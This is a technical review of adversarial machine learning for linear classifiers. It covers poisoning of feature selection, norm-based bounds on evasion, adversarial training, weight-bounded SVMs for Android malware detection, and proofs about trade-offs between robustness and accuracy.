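Feature selection depends on the training data, so an attacker who can add to that data can influence which features the classifier uses. An early test suggested that selection helps against poisoning. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) tried to make naive Bayes block legitimate mail by adding about a hundred random common English words to each spam in Ling-Spam, in both the training and test emails.

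Poisoning lowered the share of blocked emails that really were spam from 85% to 67% when the filter used all features, and from 94% to 84% when it used only the most informative words. Given the size of the collection, this means the filter with all features blocked about 87 of the 2,412 legitimate emails before the attack and 235 after it, while the filter with fewer words blocked about 28 before and 88 after. Poisoning did a lot of damage to both filters, but the one with fewer words did better with and without the attack.

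The spammer in that test added words at random and didn't try to interfere with the feature selection. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, designed poisoned files to interfere with it. They attacked three methods that fit a linear score and keep the features with the largest weights. LASSO uses an L1 penalty, ridge regression penalises the squared weights, and the elastic net combines both penalties.

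The attacker starts with a few extra training files, retrains a copy of the selection method, and calculates how a small change to one of the files would alter the weights. The attacker then changes that file in the direction that most increases the error on clean data, retrains, and moves on to the next file. The attacker stops when further changes make little difference.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on PDF malware with 114 keywords and 300 clean training files. To see how far the poisoning had changed the selection, they compared the k features chosen before the attack with the k chosen after it:

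I = (r d − k²) / (k(d − k))

Here r is the number of features the two sets share, and d is the total number of features. If k is 30 and d is 114, two random sets share about 8 features on average, which gives an index close to 0. Identical sets give an index of 1.

For LASSO, the index fell almost to 0 when poisoned files made up less than 5% of the training data, or at most 15 files. When they made up 20%, its error had risen from 2% to 20%. An attacker who had only similar data did about as much damage as one with the real training files. Ridge regression held up somewhat better, probably because it spreads its weights over more features, so a single file has less influence on which ones it keeps.

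The training set had only 300 clean files, so each poisoned file had a large effect, and a larger set might be harder to disrupt. Still, the results show that a method can discard irrelevant features well on ordinary data and remain easy to manipulate. The L1 penalty guards against random variation between training sets, but poisoned files all push the weights in a direction the attacker has chosen. Xiao and colleagues also described, but did not test, a more selective attack that poisons the data so that the classifier relies on features that are easy to change later.

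## 2009 to 2017: matching the penalty on weights to the attack

A penalty on large weights affects both which features a classifier keeps and how far an attacker can move its score. Designers usually chose the penalty for accuracy on ordinary data, and those who also wanted security relied on the rule of thumb that evenly spread weights are harder to exploit. Research published between 2009 and 2017 gave them a more exact rule that matches each kind of attack budget to its own penalty.

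### How far a limited change can move the score

If an attacker adds δ_i to each feature i, the score of a linear classifier changes by w·δ, whatever the original input was. The worst change therefore depends only on the weights and on what the budget allows. Suppose the budget limits the size of the change, ‖δ‖, to ε. The score can then fall by at most

ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖*, the dual norm of w, is the largest value of w·δ that a change of size 1 can produce. What this comes to depends on whether the budget limits the L1, L2 or L∞ distance.

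An attacker with an L1 budget gains most by using all of it to change the feature with the largest absolute weight, which makes the attack sparse. The dual norm is that largest absolute weight, or the L∞ norm of w.

Attacks with an L∞ or L2 budget are dense. With an L∞ budget, the attacker changes every feature by ε, and the dual norm is the L1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute weights. With an L2 budget, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the dual norm is the L2 norm of w, which is √(w₁² + … + w_d²).

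Dividing an input's score by the dual norm gives the size of the smallest change that brings the score to zero. The table lists this size for filters A and B, starting from an input that scores 2.5. Their five features are again treated as pixels with brightness between 0 and 1.

| What the budget limits | Dual norm, filter A | Dual norm, filter B | Smallest change, filter A | Smallest change, filter B |
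|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 4.03 | 2.24 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Change to any one feature (L∞) | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Filter B is four times as hard to evade as filter A under the first budget, 1.8 times as hard under the second and no harder under the third. Whether B is more secure than A therefore depends on the budget, even though B's weights are perfectly even.

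Small weights alone don't make a classifier secure. Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten multiplies both the dual norm and the score by ten, so the attacker needs exactly the same change as before. A penalty helps only if it lowers the dual norm by a larger factor than it lowers the scores of the inputs the classifier has to catch.

In *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Russu (2017) derived the limits for L1 and L2 budgets. Russu concluded that designers should penalise the largest weight if they expect sparse attacks, and the L2 norm if they expect dense attacks limited by straight-line distance. A standard support vector machine already penalises the L2 norm.

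### The loss under the worst attack

Hinge loss and logistic loss both fall as y·g(x) rises, so the attack that lowers y·g(x) the most also causes the highest loss. For a linear classifier, the designer doesn't have to search for that attack. It is enough to subtract the largest possible drop from y·g(x):

worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖*)

worst-case logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−y·g(x) + ε‖w‖*))

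Minimising the sum of either loss over the training data is adversarial training, that is, training on inputs altered in the worst way the attack budget allows. Designers can usually only approximate the worst alteration for neural networks, but the formula here is exact. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the logistic version for attacks with an L∞ budget, and *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses it for an L2 budget.

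The next table shows both losses for the input that scores 2.5.

| Attack | Lowest score, A | Lowest score, B | Hinge loss, A | Hinge loss, B | Logistic loss, A | Logistic loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Sparse: total change of 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Dense: every feature by up to 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Training against the sparse attack favours filter B under either loss. Training against the dense attack gives no reason to prefer B on this input, and A would then be the better choice because B blocks the supplier's email by mistake.

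The word-deletion method of Globerson and Roweis models the spammer's options more closely than a limit on a norm does, but it makes the training problem much larger. A limit on a norm adds only one term to the problem, so training takes little more computation than usual.

### What still separates the two methods

A support vector machine and a logistic regression with the same weights and bias are equally easy to evade, because the loss function no longer matters to an attacker once training has finished. Any difference in security must come from how the two methods learn their weights.

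One cause is the shape of the loss. In adversarial training, an email stops affecting the weights under hinge loss once its worst-case value of y·g(x) reaches 1, but under logistic loss it always keeps some influence. That influence is proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 0.82 at a worst-case value of −1.5 and still 0.22 at 1.25. Logistic regression therefore keeps adjusting the weights to protect emails that already withstand the attack assumed in training. This may help if real attacks are stronger than expected, but it can also make the weights less suited to emails near the threshold.

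The two methods eventually choose the same direction for the weights in one special case, when some linear classifier without a bias gets every training input right even under the worst attack. Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training of logistic regression by gradient descent then turns the weights towards the direction with the widest worst-case margin. A support vector machine that permits no margin violations would choose the same direction if it trained on all the altered inputs. But logistic regression approaches it extremely slowly. In an example with two training points, the remaining gap after t steps shrinks like (ln ln t)/(ln t), which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Designers stop training long before then, so the two methods can produce different weights even when they would eventually agree.

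The other cause is how strongly the designer regularises each method. Ordinary logistic regression has no special protection against dense attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of handwritten threes and sevens without an attack and 99% under an attack with ε = 0.25. The remedies were adversarial training, which places ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss, and an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside it.

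The two remedies look alike, but the term inside the loss has less and less effect as an input moves further to the correct side of the decision boundary. The penalty outside the loss "fails to deactivate in the case of good margin", so it keeps shrinking the weights at full strength. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) similarly describes adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss, and the penalty on squared weights as rescaling the loss.

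The same number can therefore stand for very different strengths of regularisation. In the 2014 experiments on neural networks, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. An L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that, was too strong and left the network with an error of over 5% on its training data. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but brought no benefit. Adversarial training also has a limit, because it worsens the fit of a classifier that already fits its training data poorly.

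A difference in the strength of regularisation may therefore explain part of logistic regression's advantage in the 2014 spam experiment.

### What an ordinary penalty protects against

Most classifiers in use have a penalty outside the loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, worked out what kind of attack such a penalty guards against. They imagined an adversary who may move any of the n training inputs, as long as all the moves together stay within one budget c:

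‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_n‖ ≤ c

They proved that finding the classifier with the lowest total hinge loss after the worst such moves is the same problem as minimising

c‖w‖* + the sum of the ordinary hinge losses

The proof has two steps. First, moving input i by δ_i can raise its hinge loss by at most ‖w‖* × ‖δ_i‖, so all the moves together can raise the total by at most c‖w‖*. Second, the adversary can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one input that is already on the wrong side of the threshold, where the hinge loss rises linearly and the entire move adds to it.

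The second step works only if every linear classifier gets at least one training input wrong, so the theorem requires training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. The five-word filters show why. Filter B wrongly blocks the supplier's email, which gives it a hinge loss of 1.5. With a total budget of 1, the adversary can insert word 1 into that email and raise the loss to 2.5. The increase of 1 is exactly c times B's largest weight. Filter A gets both the spam and the supplier's email right. Its largest weight is 4, but the worst the adversary can do is insert word 1 into the supplier's email, which raises the total loss from 0 to only 3.25 because the adversary uses part of the budget to move the email to the point where the loss begins. When the data are separable, the penalty gives only an upper limit on the damage.

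The theorem also requires the attacker's possible moves to be bounded and symmetric, so that the attacker can push the score equally far up or down. The norm budgets above meet this condition. It fails when an attacker can add keywords to a PDF file but not remove them.

A standard support vector machine penalises ½ w·w instead of ‖w‖₂. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes no difference except to the value of the constant, so the standard machine is also the solution to a robust problem. Comparing the conditions for the minimum of each problem gives the budget that a trained machine implies:

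c = ‖w‖₂ / C

If training with C = 1 had produced filter B, the implied budget would be 2.24. This budget covers all the training emails together. With 10,000 emails, it averages about 0.0002 per email, and the features run from 0 to 1.

Each spammer can make the worst change to their own email regardless of what other spammers do, so each input should have its own limit, as in the worst-case losses above, rather than share a budget with the others. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided per-input limits because they considered it too cautious to assume that all the inputs move in their worst directions at once. To cover every case that a shared budget c allows, each of the n inputs would need the full budget c, and the resulting penalty could be up to n times as large.

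Their objection is sound for measurement errors, which aren't coordinated against the classifier. It is much weaker for spam, because every spammer who knows the filter has a reason to disguise the same words. Designers can therefore use the theorem to choose which norm to penalise, but if they set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation on unaltered email, it may be far too weak for the attacks they expect.

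Xu and colleagues suggested two ways to set the strength of the penalty. A designer who can assign probabilities to the total disturbance can use its expected value as the penalty's weight. Or the designer can split the training data in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and use the differences to choose both the norm and its weight. The second method would capture natural variation between emails, but not a spammer's response to the filter.

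Logistic regression has a similar interpretation, but the proof needs a more flexible adversary. The slope of the logistic loss is always below 1, so moving a few emails a limited distance does slightly less damage than the penalty implies. Researchers therefore treated the training data as a probability distribution and limited the average distance the adversary can move it, known as the Wasserstein distance. The adversary can then move a tiny share of the probability very far, to where the slope is almost 1.

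*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) introduced this approach, and *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) recovered both norm-penalised logistic regression and support vector machines exactly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that, in this setting, the penalty's weight equals the adversary's budget and the penalty is the dual of the norm that measures the adversary's moves. The rule for choosing a norm is therefore the same for both methods. According to *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019), the robust form of logistic regression matches the ordinary penalised problem only if the labels contain no errors.

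It does not carry over easily to nonlinear classifiers. A support vector machine with a kernel is linear only in a transformed space, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues applies to an adversary whose moves are limited in that space. Attackers change the original input, and as Russu notes, changing a single feature can alter nearly all the kernel values. He recommends choosing the kernel to suit the attack instead, using L1 distance for sparse attacks and L2 distance for dense ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found that training methods based on the bound in the transformed space are often more conservative than necessary.

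### Five penalties under attack

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), Demontis, Russu and colleagues tested how much the choice of penalty matters in practice. They trained support vector machines with five different penalties and attacked each one using perfect knowledge of its weights.

A penalty on the largest weight, called the infinity norm, matches a sparse attack. It tends to push all the weights to the same absolute size, so it leaves hardly any at zero, which is a drawback on phones and other small devices. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty:

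(1 − ρ)(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) + ρ max|w_i|

The first part of the penalty pushes weak weights to zero, and the second limits the strongest one. Raising ρ towards 1 makes the classifier more secure, and lowering it makes the classifier sparser. The penalty gets its name because, with two weights, the points with equal penalty form an octagon.

The spam test used 200 words, chosen by information gain from the first 5,000 emails of TREC 2007. The attacker could insert or remove any of them. The PDF test used counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could only raise the counts, up to the highest value seen in training. Each test used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, half for training and half for testing, and the results were averaged over five runs.

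For each of the five penalties, the table gives Russu's figures for the share of weights set to zero and the evenness of the weights. Evenness here is the average absolute weight divided by the largest, a simpler formula than the one from 2010.

| Penalty | What it penalises | Zero weights, PDF | Evenness, PDF | Zero weights, spam | Evenness, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Squared L2 norm | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
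| Infinity norm | Largest weight | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| 1-norm | Sum of absolute weights | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | Mix of 1-norm and squared L2 norm | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | Mix of 1-norm and largest weight | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

The infinity norm was the most secure against sparse attacks on both spam and PDF files, as expected from the dual norm. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with fewer weights. In the PDF test, it set more than two-thirds of the weights to zero and was still more secure than the standard machine, which used them all. Its weights were less even than the standard machine's, but Demontis and colleagues point out that the evenness formula doesn't account for an attacker who can only add keywords.

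They chose each machine's settings to maximise a score that added the evenness of the weights and the share of zero weights to the ordinary accuracy measure. Evenness counted twice as much for spam as for PDF files, which helps explain why the octagonal machine kept most of the spam words but discarded most of the PDF keywords. Because the score favours even and sparse weights, a designer who tuned for accuracy alone might see different gaps between the five penalties.

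Images of handwritten digits allowed tests of dense attacks as well. The attacker tried to make the classifier mistake a nine for an eight, either with a total change of 2,000 grey levels (sparse) or within a straight-line distance of 250 (dense). The table shows the scores of one attacked image. A positive score means the classifier still recognised the nine.

| Penalty | Score after sparse attack | Score after dense attack |
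|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Infinity norm | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| 1-norm | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

The infinity-norm and octagonal machines withstood the sparse attack but not the dense one, and the standard and elastic-net machines did the opposite. Each machine has its own scale, so only the signs are comparable across rows. The elastic net's 1.8 therefore doesn't prove that it was more secure than the standard machine, at 0.24.

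Russu also compared the standard and infinity-norm machines on whole test sets of digits, which gives stronger evidence than one image. At a 1% false positive rate, the infinity-norm machine was much more secure against sparse attacks, and the standard machine was much more secure against dense ones. He also tried penalising errors on malicious and legitimate inputs differently, since attackers alter only the malicious ones. This added only a little security, because it is difficult to catch more altered inputs this way while keeping false positives at 1%.

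The L1 penalty's poor performance against sparse attacks contradicts the advice of Wang, Liu and Chawla, who recommended it based on a spammer who picked words at random. The penalty is poorly suited to a spammer who knows the weights, because it limits the damage from small changes to every feature, often by concentrating the weight on a few of them.

The penalty can also be matched to the attack by degrees. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact error of linear classifiers in a model with normally distributed features and very large numbers of features and training examples. They added various penalties to adversarial training against attacks with an L∞ budget, for which the matching penalty is the L1 norm. The L1 penalty had its greatest advantage over the L2 penalty when attacks were strong and training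 data scarce. As the attack grew stronger, the best penalty shifted gradually from L2 to L1, and at intermediate strengths a penalty between the two did better than either. A designer who expects weak attacks and has plenty of data therefore gains little from switching to the matching norm, at least in this model.

### Bounded weights for Android malware

The spam and PDF tests used a few hundred features at most. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea on a larger scale to Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that is light enough to run on a phone. Drebin examines an app's files without running the app, records which of a long list of text strings are present, and passes the result to a linear support vector machine. Some strings come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and the permissions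 it requests. The others come from the program code and include network addresses and calls to system functions.

An app's features are either present or absent, so an attacker who has changed the one with the heaviest weight has to move on to the next. For K changes, the average drop in the score per change is at most

(|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ max|w_i|

where |w₍₁₎| is the largest absolute weight, |w₍₂₎| the second largest, and so on. For three changes, the left side is 1.5 for filter A, well below its largest weight of 4. For filter B both sides are 1. Limiting the largest weight thus puts a ceiling on the damage, and the ceiling is exact when the weights are equal or the attacker makes only one change.

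The new method, Sec-SVM, keeps the usual training problem of a support vector machine, including the penalty ½ w·w, but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. After each small training step, the program resets any weight that has crossed a bound to that bound. The effect is much like adding an infinity-norm penalty. An advantage of bounds is that a designer can set them separately for each feature, according to how easily an attacker can change it, but in the experiments all features shared the same pair of bounds.

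Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, used another 30,000 to simulate attackers with limited knowledge, and tested on the rest. The apps had more than a million features, of which they kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between benign and malicious apps. Dropping the rest did not noticeably reduce Drebin's accuracy.

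They chose the bounds by cross-validation from nine combinations, maximising

detection without attack + λ × average detection under attack

with detection measured at a 1% false positive rate and λ set to 0.01. With so small a λ, raising the average detection under attack by 50 percentage points counts for no more than half a percentage point of detection on unaltered apps. The procedure therefore accepts only a very small loss of accuracy, even for a large gain in security.

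On unaltered apps, the most accurate detector averaged 50 support vector machines trained on random subsets of the apps and features. It caught more than 96% of the malware. The standard support vector machine came next, and Sec-SVM was only slightly less accurate.

They then attacked each detector with perfect knowledge of its weights. The attacker could add any feature but remove only those found in the code, because removing a permission or component from the manifest would stop the app from working. The standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after 15. Demontis and colleagues describe this as about a tenfold improvement, though 15 is 7.5 times 2.

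The weights account for much of the difference. The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM, 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. These figures are roughly comparable because all three use the same target margin of 1 and the same value of C. Averaging evened out the weights somewhat, as Kolcz and Teo had intended, but bounding them directly worked better.

Sec-SVM also changed the kind of alteration attackers had to make. Against the standard machine, the simulated attacker mostly added features that are rare in malware, such as the permission to use account credentials, which only 0.05% of the malicious apps requested. Adding a permission is easy and doesn't interfere with what the app does. The bounds that cross-validation selected for Sec-SVM allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a benign app, so the attacker gained more by removing features.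 The feature it changed most often, present in 46% of the malicious apps, was a call that reads the name of the phone network. Hiding such a call takes careful programming, and a mistake can stop the app from running. Counting changes may therefore understate Sec-SVM's advantage over the standard machine.

Demontis and colleagues also trained a version of Sec-SVM only on manifest features, which an attacker can't remove. They hoped this would make it harder to disguise malware as a benign app. This version detected significantly fewer unaltered malicious apps than the other three detectors. Restricting the features therefore traded accuracy for security, whereas bounding the weights of the full feature set improved security with almost no loss of accuracy.

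Even the full version of Sec-SVM missed 40% of the malware when the attacker knew its weights and could make 15 changes. With enough changes, malicious apps had almost the same features as benign ones, and no penalty or bounds can separate two apps with identical features. The researchers also altered lists of features instead of building working apps, and they did not test attackers who encrypt the whole program so that Drebin has little code to read.

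## 2018 to 2026: whether security must cost accuracy

Bounding the weights of the Android malware detector made it more secure with almost no loss of accuracy. The monotonic malware detector gained its guarantee but missed more unaltered malware. Neither experiment shows whether a better design could have kept both accuracy and security. From 2018, researchers tried to answer that question with proofs, mostly for dense attacks on images.

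*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted formula for L∞ distance, fooling a classifier with 80% accuracy takes a change about a third as large as the change needed to fool one with 60% accuracy. This comparison can't show that the pattern is unavoidable, because the classifiers' designers may have aimed for accuracy and ignored security.

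### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and secure. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

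Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A designer who wants accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, the mean it would have under the opposite label. The strong feature hardly changes. A classifier that averages the weak features is now wrong 99.9% of the time.

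The proof that every accurate classifier has this weakness takes only a few steps. Let e₁ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its total error without attack is

p e₁ + (1 − p) e₂

An attacked input with label +1 and x₁ = +1 looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. To get the attacked input right, the classifier has to answer +1, which would be a mistake on the unaltered one. Averaged over both labels, this happens at rate e₂. By the same reasoning, the classifier is right at rate e₁ on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

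p e₂ + (1 − p) e₁

Because p is at least one half, this is never more than p/(1 − p) times the total error without attack. A classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ thus has a robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one that is 96% accurate can have at most 76%. At 95% accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

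The proof makes no assumption about the form of the classifier or the amount of training data, so neither a neural network nor more examples would help. Tsipras and colleagues also worked out what a linear support vector machine learns from such data when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training gives an accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives p for both. In the worst-case loss for linear models, a weak feature adds η to the score on average for each unit of weight, but the attack subtracts at least 2η, so adversarial training sets the feature's weight to zero. The argument also applies to logistic regression, so switching between it and a support vector machine would not help the designer.

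A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens behaved similarly. After ordinary training, it gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label. After adversarial training, it used only pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold that depended on the attack budget. Tsipras and colleagues then applied ordinary training to only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised its accuracy but made it less robust.

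In the constructed example, whether accuracy and security conflict depends on the attack. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features still gives the right label 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does without an attack. If the attacker can change only one feature, but by as much as 2, the best target is the strong feature. A classifier that relies on it is then wrong whenever that feature was originally right, whereas changing one weak feature moves the average by only 0.0002. Averaging the weak features is therefore both more accurate and more secure against this attacker. Spammers are more like this attacker than the one in the proof, who can change every feature.

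### Splitting robust error in two

A robust classifier has to get an input right and also keep its answer when the attacker changes the input. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated these requirements:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack within the budget to change its answer.

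The five-word filters show how the two parts can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in the 1,000 emails on which filter B wrongly blocks 20 legitimate messages, spammers can change one word while legitimate mail stays the same.

| Filter | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 0% | 2% |

Filter A makes no mistakes on unaltered email, but a spammer can get every spam message past it by removing word 1. Filter B has more natural error but far less robust error.

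Zhang, Xing and colleagues also gave an example in which the most accurate classifier is the least secure. The inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes, and the attacker can move an input by up to ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but the attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

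That example depends on a questionable definition of an error. Moving an input into the next stripe changes its true class. Liu (2026) calls this a relevant perturbation in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. If errors are judged against the class of the altered input, the classifier that follows the stripes makes none. For spam, however, the original label is the right standard, because a disguised spam message is still spam.

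The training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues built on this split is called TRADES. It minimises the average of

loss(g(x), y) + β × the largest loss(g(x), g(x′)) over all x′ within the attack budget

The first term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The other penalises answers that change under attack, and β sets how much that matters. (The paper writes β as 1/λ, so its λ works in the opposite direction to the trade-off parameter used elsewhere.)

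The method works with both hinge loss and logistic loss, but its guarantee is stronger for hinge loss. If the average hinge loss is within 0.01 of its lowest possible value, the natural error is within 0.01 of its own lowest possible value. If the average logistic loss, measured in bits, is within 0.01 of its lowest possible value, the natural error can be up to about 0.12 above its lowest. These are limits for the worst possible data, and the two losses are on different scales, so the comparison does not show that support vector machines make fewer errors in practice.

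The next table shows the effect of increasing β on two image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and the limit was 0.031.

| β | Accuracy, MNIST | Robust accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
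| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off was small for the digits, where losing a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy gained more than four points of robust accuracy. It was larger for the photographs and worsened as β increased. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lost 4.3 points of accuracy and gained 18 points of robust accuracy, while raising it from 1 to 5 lost another 5.3 points and gained only 6. These figures come from one type of network and one training method, so they do not establish that the loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

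### Exact answers for overlapping classes

For normally distributed data, mathematicians can calculate the best possible classifier and how much accuracy is lost to security. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues studied two classes centred at μ and −μ, with independent features of variance 1 and an attacker who can move each input a straight-line distance of up to ε. The most damaging attack moves every input the full distance towards the other class. Classifying the attacked inputs is therefore the same problem as classifying unattacked inputs from two classes whose centres are closer together, and the best classifier is still linear.

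The weights stay proportional to μ, and only the threshold changes. Measured along the line between the two centres, the best threshold is

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖ − ε))

where π is the share of inputs in the positive class. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is the same for every budget, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. If one class is rarer, the best threshold under attack moves towards it. The table gives the results for ‖μ‖ = 1, a positive class that makes up 20% of inputs, and ε = 0.5.

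| Threshold chosen for | Threshold | Error without attack | Error under attack | Share of the rarer class missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Robust accuracy | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

Dobriban and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind can have both the lowest error without attack and the lowest error under attack. But the threshold that minimizes error under attack misses nearly two-thirds of the rarer class, which few designers would accept if that class were malware.

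This trade-off matters less for a malware detector or spam filter, because the calculation assumes that the attacker alters inputs of both classes. If the attacker alters only the rarer class, the best threshold in this example is 0.67, almost the same as without an attack. If the classes are equally common, altering only one moves the best threshold from 0 to −0.25, while altering both leaves it at 0. A designer who fixes the false positive rate in advance doesn't face this trade-off, because the weights are the same in every case.

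The loss of accuracy also shrinks quickly as the attack gets weaker. Choosing the most robust threshold adds 2.5 percentage points to the error without attack when ε is 0.5, but only about 0.05 points when ε is 0.1.

Weights do have to change when some features vary more than others. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the most robust classifier for two equally common classes with any pattern of variances. If the features are independent and feature i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², the best weights are

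without attack: w_i = μ_i / σ_i²

under attack: w_i = μ_i / (σ_i² + τ)

where τ is the number for which τ‖w‖₂ equals the attack budget. The most accurate classifier gives a large weight to a feature that hardly varies, even if the two classes differ on it only slightly. An attacker can easily cover so small a difference. Adding τ to each variance reduces the weight of such features the most.

For example, let feature 1 have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and let feature 2 have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. With a budget of 0.5 in straight-line distance, τ is about 0.85.

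| Weights chosen for | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20 | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Robust accuracy | 0.43 | 86.1% | 70.6% |

The designer must give up more than 12 points of accuracy to reach the highest possible robust accuracy. Neither a more complex model nor more data would reduce this loss, because the weights in the lower row are the best any classifier can use against this attack. If the two features had the same variance, both formulas would give weights in the same proportions and the trade-off would disappear.

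Kumano's main theorem is about learning these weights from ordinary examples. It applies to linear transformers, which are simplified versions of the neural networks behind today's language models and are used in proofs. The network takes N labelled examples of a new task, which need not contain any attacks, and classifies another input without further training. Kumano proved that if such a network has enough layers and has had adversarial training on many related tasks, its robust error on a new task approaches the lowest possible value, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A network with ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training can still lower accuracy on unattacked inputs when data are unlimited, as in the two-feature example.

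### The effect of a limited training set

A designer with a finite training set doesn't know the means and variances and may do worse than these formulas on both measures. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) calculated what adversarial training of a linear classifier achieves when the numbers of examples and features are both large. The result depends on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning some linear classifier gets every training input right even under the worst attack.

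| Attack budget | Effect on accuracy, robustly separable data | Effect on accuracy, other data |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (straight-line distance) | None | Improves it |
| L∞ (change to any one feature) | Lowers it | Improves it at first, then lowers it as the budget grows |

On separable data, training finds the direction with the widest margin. An L2 attack reduces the margin by ε in every direction, so the best direction is the same with or without the attack. An L∞ attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on the direction, so adversarial training produces different weights. In simulations with 400 features, the measured accuracies closely matched the predicted ones.

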